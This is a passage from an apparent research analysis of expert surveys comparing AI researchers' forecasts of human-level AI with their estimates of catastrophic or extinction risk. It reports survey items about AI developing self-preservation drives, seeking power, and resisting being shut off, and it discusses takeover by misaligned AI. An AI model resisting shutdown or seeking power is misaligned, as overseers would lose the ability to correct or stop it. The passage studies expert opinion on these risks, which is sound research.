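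Every respondent also received a question about how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category is defined more loosely than existential catastrophe, because extinction is only an example of it.

### The comparison over time

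| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |

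The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger shift. Among respondents who named the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance, the average wait, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years.

The median is poorly suited to detecting changes in risk estimates, however. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered between 5% and just under 10%, and presumably most of them wrote 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of those who wrote 5%, even if other respondents' estimates change. In 2022, 48% answered 10% or more, and another two percentage points would have raised the median to 10%. Both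 the mean and the share answering at least 10% fell from 2022 to 2023, so the sample's risk estimates dropped even though the median stayed at 5%.

Grace and colleagues summarize a 2019 survey of this population by Baobao Zhang and others, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2% rather than 5%. The survey offered the same five outcomes to authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%, the same as in 2016.

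From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date hardly moved, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved. A year later, researchers expected HLMI much sooner but were no more afraid of the outcome. For the group as a whole, beliefs about timelines and outcomes seem to have changed more or less independently.

The surveys did not follow the same people over time, so a change in the mix of respondents could look like a change in opinion, or hide one. The added venues probably don't explain the earlier dates, because in 2023 authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and the other authors gave 50% dates for HLMI within about three months of each other.

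The risk answers are less reliable, because many people left the 2022 survey early. Only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcome question that year, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 missing researchers would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the 2022 share at 10% or more would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall to 38% in 2023. There's no reason to think the losses were that one-sided, but a milder imbalance could account for part of the fall. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions, which may have affected the answers.

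Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed public letters about AI safety, and governments began to consider regulation. A researcher might have shortened their timeline because of ChatGPT and felt reassured by the letters and the prospect of regulation. If so, shorter timelines could have raised risk estimates in 2023 while the reassurance lowered them by a similar amount.

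### What the assumption about HLMI removes

AI Impacts introduced the outcome question with "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." The answers therefore estimate P(C given A) in the identity from the first section, where A is now the arrival of HLMI. They don't estimate P(A), and the question sets no deadline.

Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of ever arriving and another is certain it will arrive. If both think an extremely bad outcome has a 5% chance once HLMI exists, both should answer 5% to this question, although their overall estimates of the risk from HLMI are 0.5% and 5%. If the first researcher also became certain, their overall estimate would rise tenfold but their answer would stay the same. The steady median is therefore not evidence against the claim that doubt about the arrival of powerful AI keeps people's overall risk estimates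 low.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes the arrival of HLMI for granted, and that almost any answer to a question that assumes it could support alarming conclusions. His objection is a fair warning against quoting the 5% as researchers' overall estimate of the danger. But the assumption is useful for separating doubt about capability from other sources of disagreement.

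Respondents' answers differed widely even when all of them were told to assume HLMI. 42% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, 38% put it at 10% or more, and some put it above 50%. If respondents followed the instruction, doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive cannot explain any of this spread. Part of it probably comes from beliefs about how AI systems will behave. AI Impacts asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

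Other beliefs about capability could also contribute, since the assumption specifies so little. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. Respondents may therefore have differed in when they pictured HLMI arriving and how far they pictured AI progressing beyond it.

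The comparison over time is relevant to the idea that a later arrival is safer because it leaves more time to prepare. If researchers applied McAleese's rate of about one percentage point a year to HLMI, expecting it 13 years sooner should have raised their conditional risk estimates by about 13 points. The mean instead fell by five points. Few researchers can have been making an adjustment of that size, unless the news of 2023 reassured them by a similar amount. Many had perhaps never connected their timelines to their risk estimates.

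Another possible reason the median risk held steady is that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but did not clearly come to expect faster progress after it. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, the median answer was 10% in both 2016 and 2023. The median for thirty years after HLMI rose from 50% to 60%. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in the progress after HLMI would have had little reason to revise their risk estimate.

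### Three direct questions about extinction

Each respondent who reached the end of the survey also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents were not told to assume HLMI, so doubts about AI capability could lower their answers. The table gives the 2023 results.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
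|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The direct questions, which did not assume HLMI, produced a mean of 16.2%, while the outcome question, which did, produced a mean of 9%. If doubt about HLMI were holding down the overall estimates, the direct questions should have produced the lower mean, so this comparison does not measure the effect of that doubt.

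Question format is a likelier explanation than researchers' beliefs for why the mean overall risk exceeded the mean risk given HLMI. Overall risk can be higher only if disaster is more likely without HLMI than with it. A few researchers might think so, for instance because they expect misuse of weaker AI to cause a disaster first, but hardly enough of them to move the mean this far. The outcome question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, only one of which was extremely bad, while the direct questions asked about a bad outcome on its own and also mentioned disempowerment. This difference in format was enough to hide any reduction in researchers' estimates due to doubt about HLMI.

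Respondents to the second question gave extinction through loss of control a higher median and mean probability than others gave extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The result resembles YouGov's polling, where people were more concerned about the end of humanity when the question named a cause.

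The time limit in the third question allows a rough test of the deadline effect. The mean was only 1.8 points lower than without the limit, and some of that difference may be chance. A drop this small is about what one would expect if respondents had HLMI in mind, because its 50% date of 2047 is so far before the deadline that the limit excludes little. It would be surprising if they had full automation of labor in mind, because with a 50% date of 2116, nearly half of the probability falls after the deadline. Or perhaps most respondents had no particular date in mind and would have written 5% or 10% under almost any limit.

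Regional differences hint that earlier timelines go with higher estimates of overall risk. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. The Asian graduates' median answer to the direct questions was 10%, compared with 5% for graduates of European and North American universities. On the outcome question, which told everyone to assume HLMI, their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. We would expect this pattern if earlier timelines raised people's overall estimates but not their conditional ones.

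This hint is weak. Two of the three direct questions had no time limit, so expecting HLMI 11 years sooner should make little difference to the answers, unless people who expect it early are also more confident that it will arrive at all. Medians that jump between round numbers can exaggerate a small difference. Graduates of Asian universities also had a higher median for extremely good outcomes, 15% against 10%.

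The public's answers depended heavily on the question format, so a researcher who writes 5% may not mean it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. This is a persuasive argument that rounding doesn't explain the median, but it doesn't show that researchers would still answer 5% after seeing the odds of a lightning strike.

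Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential threat is not their concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

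### How much a timeline depends on the question

In 2023, the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. The dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the automation question, respondents had also forecast the automation of four particular occupations and named one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have drawn their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate.

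Timeline estimates also depend on whether respondents answer in years or in probabilities. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach fixed probabilities, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

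Grace (2022) reports the same pattern in the previous survey, with 29 years for the first format and 46 for the second. Both figures had fallen by 12 years by the next survey. The format strongly affects how long the estimated timelines are but seems not to have affected how much they changed, so the shift toward earlier dates is more credible than any of the dates.

This instability makes a link between timelines and risk much harder to detect. A researcher whose answer implies HLMI in 34 years may hold the same view as a colleague whose answer implies 17, but an analysis that pooled the two question formats would treat them as disagreeing. As with the public's risk estimates, this noise weakens any observed correlation. Comparing people only with others who received the same format would remove this part of the noise.

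### Later surveys and the person-by-person comparison

All of these figures date from October 2023, and expectations have changed since. Grace and colleagues note that on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for when the first general AI system would be announced moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Grace led another survey in 2024 and wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that the results were coming soon.

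*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. That survey did not offer stopping as an option, so the two results are not directly comparable. We also can't infer when researchers expect HLMI from their preference for slower progress.

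The better test is whether individual researchers who expect HLMI sooner also give higher risk estimates. Grace and colleagues break down the risk answers by region, seniority, type of employer and amount of prior thought, but they don't report a correlation with timelines. The anonymized answers are public, so others can calculate one. Heninger looked informally at a few pairs of answers from 2022, which did not seem correlated.

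Even with questions assigned at random, enough people answered each combination to analyze. About 1,700 respondents in 2023 gave a usable HLMI forecast, and nearly all of them answered the outcome question. Their answers could show whether people who expect HLMI sooner think it more dangerous, but not how doubt about its arrival affects risk estimates, because the outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist. The direct questions about extinction are the right ones for studying that effect. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, roughly 800 people should have answered both the HLMI question and the extinction question with no time limit, and roughly 400 should have answered the HLMI question and the extinction question with a 100-year limit. Splitting each group by answer format would halve those numbers, but a moderate correlation would still be visible. Surveys such as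 Field's have looked for correlations of this kind between individual researchers' beliefs.

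## Individual experts: do those with longer timelines report less risk?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected timelines and risk estimates from thousands of AI researchers but didn't publish the correlation between the two. Several smaller studies have compared the beliefs of individual experts. The most direct one correlated experts' expected dates for AGI with their probabilities of catastrophe, but its respondents already worked on existential risk.

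### Field's survey and the "too far away" statement

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS. The others were doctoral students, a few professional contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship program that supported the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the seven that concern AI's capability, controllability or danger, with average ratings in the last three columns.

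| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
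| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many of these experts doubted that AGI was close, and few thought existing methods could produce it. In a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI.

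Similar shares of respondents thought AGI too far away to worry about (42%) and thought catastrophic risks overstated (43%), but these were not necessarily the same people. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% of respondents must have agreed with that and also thought AGI too far away to worry about. That is almost half of the 42%.

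These experts may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent replied that unethical corporations are a more pressing danger than evil AI, and another pointed to slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Others answered with doubts about AI's capability, including one who wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI at all.

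The "too far away" statement is a poor measure of timelines because it combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 might agree with it if they think preparation will take ten years, but disagree if they think it will take fifty. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and considers it harmless has no good answer, because distance isn't the reason they don't worry. Because the statement itself dismisses AI risk, people who agree with it will probably agree with other dismissals too, whatever date they expect. Field calls the statement highly correlated with other beliefs, but that is weak evidence that expected dates affect concern.

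Of the professional groups, safety researchers were the least inclined to think AGI is too far away and by far the least inclined to think the risks are overstated, which fits the common explanation. Contrary to that explanation, academics agreed more than industry respondents that AGI is too far away, but less that the risks are overstated. These comparisons involve only about ten safety researchers and fewer than twenty industry respondents, and the difference between academics and industry could easily be chance.

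### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field found that many of the answers fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned.

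Field displayed the clusters as a network, connecting two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 in either direction. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The network includes five of the nine statements, all about control, goals or danger, but neither of the two about when or how AGI will arrive. This suggests that beliefs about control separate worried experts from unworried ones more sharply than beliefs about capability do, though the sample is too small to rank similar correlations reliably.

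A person can see AI as a tool and still have high expectations of it, but some respondents connected the two issues. One wrote that current language models lack the reasoning needed to synthesize new knowledge and have no motives of their own.

For the network's "timelines" item, Field asked respondents when we *should* build AGI, rather than when they expected it, with options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while those who wanted it never built gave 1.8. A reader who mistook these preferences for forecasts would conclude that experts with short timelines worry least, the reverse of the common explanation. People who consider AGI dangerous would naturally prefer to delay it, so their preference probably follows from their view of the risk and can't help to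 explain it.

Field attributes low concern to many experts not knowing the research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar people were with the idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Among respondents who knew at least fairly well what "scalable oversight" is (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

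Concern could also lead people to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, who know the concepts and worry about the risks, could account for most of the −0.23 correlation on their own. They rated the "overstated" item about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. Suppose they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher, and that familiarity ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 (both figures are invented). That would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

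Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random and then repeated the nine statements. One passage, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described dramatic AI progress in the near future, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. This tests whether believing AGI is near makes people worry only if the Aschenbrenner passage changed readers' timelines, and some readers rejected its forecasting method. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph. Only 87 people got this far in the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could also have missed a moderate effect.

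### Expected dates and risk at the 2026 Summit

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to exist. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. They also asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees allowed their answers to be published. The median year was 2033, the median risk was 25%, and the correlation between the two was −0.25, meaning that attendees with later timelines tended to report less risk.

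The link is in the direction the common explanation predicts, but it is weak. The square of 0.25 is 0.0625, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. If everyone had held the same timeline, we would expect a standard deviation of 24.2 × √(1 − 0.0625), or 23.4 points, so nearly all the disagreement about risk would remain.

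With only 59 respondents, the correlation itself is also uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert *r* into a number *z*, whose sampling error is close to a normal distribution:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.255

standard error of z = 1 / √(59 − 3) = 0.134

interval for z = −0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134 = −0.517 to 0.007

Converting the two ends back into correlations gives an interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.01. The true correlation could therefore be zero, or strong enough for timelines to account for nearly a quarter of the variation in risk estimates. A survey would need about 120 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.25. The public data from AI Impacts include several times that many people who answered questions about both timelines and risk.

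A weak correlation can easily hide a real effect of timelines on risk estimates when people expect AGI at nearly the same time. Half of the attendees gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave one later than 2045. If the standard deviation of their timelines was about four years, the best-fit line falls by 0.25 × 24.2 / 4, or about 1.5 percentage points of risk, for each year of delay. That is close to McAleese's guess of about one point a year, but the agreement may be luck, because the interval for the correlation allows anything from no decline to about three points a year.

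The question's 2100 deadline can't explain much of a decline like this, since even the latest of these dates leaves 55 years for a catastrophe to happen. Having more time to prepare could explain it, and so could a general outlook that makes some people expect both rapid progress and disaster.

The risk question was also an imperfect measure of concern about AI, because it covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause. One attendee said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and some excluded a future in which humans deliberately hand power to successors who share many of their values. These differences add variation unrelated to timelines, which probably weakens the correlation.

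Timelines made a clearer difference when the organizers asked where the field should direct more resources. Attendees who expected AGI in 2032 or earlier leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially toward spending less. The latter group may have thought such a takeover was less likely, or that work on preventing it could wait while the field dealt with something more urgent.

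### What selection does to the correlation

Several commenters on the published results objected to the sample. One argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, had given them memos defending those views, and then presented the poll as the opinion of leaders in AI safety. One of the people behind the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter noted that selection affects respondents' timelines as well as their level of concern. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety, and people who work on the harms of present AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

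Removing people with late timelines tends to shrink a correlation, because it reduces the variation that could show a link. Suppose that timelines in a wider population have a standard deviation *k* times as large as at the Summit, but that each year of delay lowers the risk estimate by the same amount and the scatter around that trend is unchanged. The correlation in the wider population would then be:

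R = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

If *k* is 2, a correlation of −0.25 at the Summit corresponds to −0.46 in the wider population. AI researchers' timelines in the 2023 AI Impacts survey varied far more than twice as much as those at the Summit. Over so wide a range, however, the assumption that risk estimates decline at a constant rate becomes doubtful, since a delay from 2090 to 2091 may not reassure people as much as a delay from 2030 to 2031.

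Selection can also reverse a correlation, or create one where none exists. Imagine 400 people whose timelines and risk estimates are unrelated:

| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early timeline | 100 | 100 |
| Late timeline | 100 | 100, none of whom attend |

The people with late timelines and low risk estimates stay away, because they have no reason to go to an event about existential risk. Among those who attend, half of the people with early timelines and all of the people with late timelines give high risk estimates. A poll at the event would suggest that expecting AGI later makes people more worried. At the real Summit, a milder version of this self-selection could have hidden part of a link between early timelines and high risk estimates.

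Social influence within a community could have the opposite effect. If members tend to adopt short timelines and high risk estimates together, those most influenced by the community will report both, even if neither belief depends on the other. The Summit's correlation could therefore be weaker or stronger than the correlation among AI researchers in general.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

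Vael Gates interviewed a much less selected group of 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them came from a random selection of submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, though researchers willing to spend up to an hour discussing the future of AI may still differ from their colleagues. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release, so the dates the researchers gave are now mainly of historical interest.

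Gates asked whether and when AI would have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said this would happen. Among these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) Gates then presented two arguments for concern. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have a dangerous incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. For each argument, 55 researchers agreed at some point.

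Researchers who thought such AI would eventually arrive were more likely to accept the arguments, with a correlation of 0.28 for the argument about designers' intentions and 0.27 for the one about shutdown. Most of those who accepted the arguments expected the AI to arrive, but many who expected it still rejected them.

The expected date had no such consistent relationship with the answers. Researchers who expected the AI in 50 to 200 years were less likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions than those who expected it earlier or later, but they were among the most likely to accept the argument about shutdown. Each of these groups contained fewer than 30 people, so the differences may be noise.

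A shared background could explain some of the link between expecting advanced AI and accepting the arguments. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to expect it, with a correlation of 0.27, and more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions, with a correlation of 0.28. The formula for a partial correlation estimates what would remain among researchers at equally ranked universities. Here E stands for expecting the AI, D for accepting the argument about designers' intentions and U for university ranking:

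(r<sub>ED</sub> − r<sub>EU</sub> × r<sub>DU</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>EU</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>DU</sub>²))

Adjusting for university ranking lowers the correlation from 0.28 to about 0.22, so ranking accounts for only a small part of the link. The adjusted figure is approximate because the three correlations cover slightly different sets of interviewees. A taste for speculative arguments, for example, could influence both answers more strongly, but Gates didn't measure it, so the same adjustment isn't possible.

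The way Gates's team classified the answers may have exaggerated the link. A researcher counted as expecting the AI, or as accepting an argument, if they said so even once, so an agreeable person would tend to score "yes" on everything. The people who classified the answers could also see the rest of each transcript, which might have influenced how they treated ambiguous remarks.

Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that developers wouldn't give an AI an objective that led to such behavior, or that humans or other AIs would oversee it. These objections concern control, much like the beliefs in Field's tool cluster. Another 17 interviewees said misuse was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals.

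Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. The later they expected advanced AI, the less interested they were, and those already working on alignment all had timelines under 50 years. Gates tended to skip this question with people who thought such AI would never arrive or who rejected the arguments, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it resembles the Summit attendees' views on resources. Timelines may affect what people think deserves attention now more than how dangerous they think AI will eventually be.

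### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The NLP Community Metasurvey, also from 2022, covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The Decoder reports that 480 people took part, which the organizers estimated was about 5% of their target group. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organizers says that the survey didn't target AGI timelines, but it did include related statements. 57% of respondents agreed that recent developments in large-scale machine learning were significant steps toward AGI, and 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war.

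Respondents who agreed with the statement about progress toward AGI were more likely to agree with the one about catastrophe, which fits the common explanation. The differences between men and women do not fit it. Only 37% of women thought language models trained on text could understand language, compared with 58% of men, yet 46% of women thought a catastrophe plausible, well above the figure for the whole sample. The organizers suggest that women and members of underrepresented minorities may be more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately.

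The comparison is limited because a person can deny that a model "understands" language while expecting it to become very powerful. Some respondents also said they would have agreed with the catastrophe statement if it had used a less extreme comparison than nuclear war. Others objected to any suggestion that an AI system makes decisions, since humans choose its design, training data and uses. Someone could reject the statement for either reason without doubting AI's capability.

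The organizers also used principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to vary together. The largest set concerned the promise of scaling up language models. Belief in a possible catastrophe was not among its most prominent answers, but was prominent in a different set, which the organizers labeled "deep learning pessimism". In that set, the belief went with the views that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that work on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future effect on the world won't be good. Among respondents who expected the field to have a bad effect, 60% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who expected a good effect.

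This looks somewhat like the general pessimism that Heninger suspected, but the tendency was slight. The pessimism component accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the survey data, and many respondents didn't fit the pattern. Almost a quarter of those who took a side expected the field to do good but also thought a catastrophe was plausible.

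## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people work on questions such as the probability of human extinction, which a survey respondent may spend a minute on. It paid them for being accurate and persuasive. Superforecasters and AI experts ended with very different estimates of AI risk, but they agreed much more closely on whether AI would become highly capable this century.

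### Participants and stages

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had built their record of accuracy on questions that looked no more than about two years ahead. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample. His team wrote to people in university labs, companies and think tanks, asked colleagues to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

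Selection probably affected both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks.

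In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone. In the second, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and participants revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third, the organizers combined these into mixed teams so that each group could try to persuade the other. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update their own again. Throughout the tournament, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning.

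All participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A fall in world population to below 5,000 also counted as extinction. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, some about AI progress.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For accuracy on questions about the near future, the Institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It calculated these with a proper scoring rule, a rule under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability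 is q then expects this penalty:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only p, and the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100, because few people will change their behavior for a small bonus that arrives in eight decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's forecasts. On each long-range question, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organizers could score these predictions as soon as they had everyone's answers.

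Reciprocal scoring relies on the target group being good at the task. If you expect superforecasters to weigh the evidence well, you can predict their answer by weighing it well yourself. But if you had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question, Karger says, you might just write 50%. It also can't correct a bias that everyone knows the target group has, since it rewards people for including that bias in their predictions.

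Karger describes a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that could soon be checked. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned money under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on short-range questions, but not that the people who score best on it know more about 2100.

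### Two gaps of different sizes

The risk medians below come from the write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the Institute. They are participants' own probabilities, not their predictions of other people's. The capability medians come from Hadshar's companion piece on timelines. The last column is the AI experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
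|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
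| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | 9.1 |

For the AGI question, participants predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, would say that AGI exists. They also predicted the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. For AI having written three New York Times bestsellers, the superforecasters' median was 2050 and the experts' was 2038.

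The 14-year difference between the forecast dates of advanced AI is too small to explain the gap in estimated risk by 2100. The earlier date leaves 54 years for a catastrophe, compared with 40 for the later date. If the danger were the same in every year after advanced AI arrived, the later date would lower the estimate by about 25%, but the superforecasters' median for catastrophe was more than 80% lower than the experts'.

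The Bostrom question allows a rough calculation of how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about AGI. If catastrophe (C) without AGI (A) is too unlikely to matter, P(C by T) is P(A by T) × P(C given A) for each deadline T. Dividing the ratio of experts' to superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe by the same ratio for AGI then gives their ratio for P(C given A). This is 35 / 9, or about 4, for 2030, about 3 for 2050 and about 5 for 2100. Superforecasters who adopted the experts' view of AGI would have raised their estimate of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.01% to 0.09%, reducing the ratio from 35 to about 4, but their estimate for 2100 only from 2.13% to about 2.5%. Doubt about capability seems to explain much of the disagreement when the deadline is close but very little when it is 2100.

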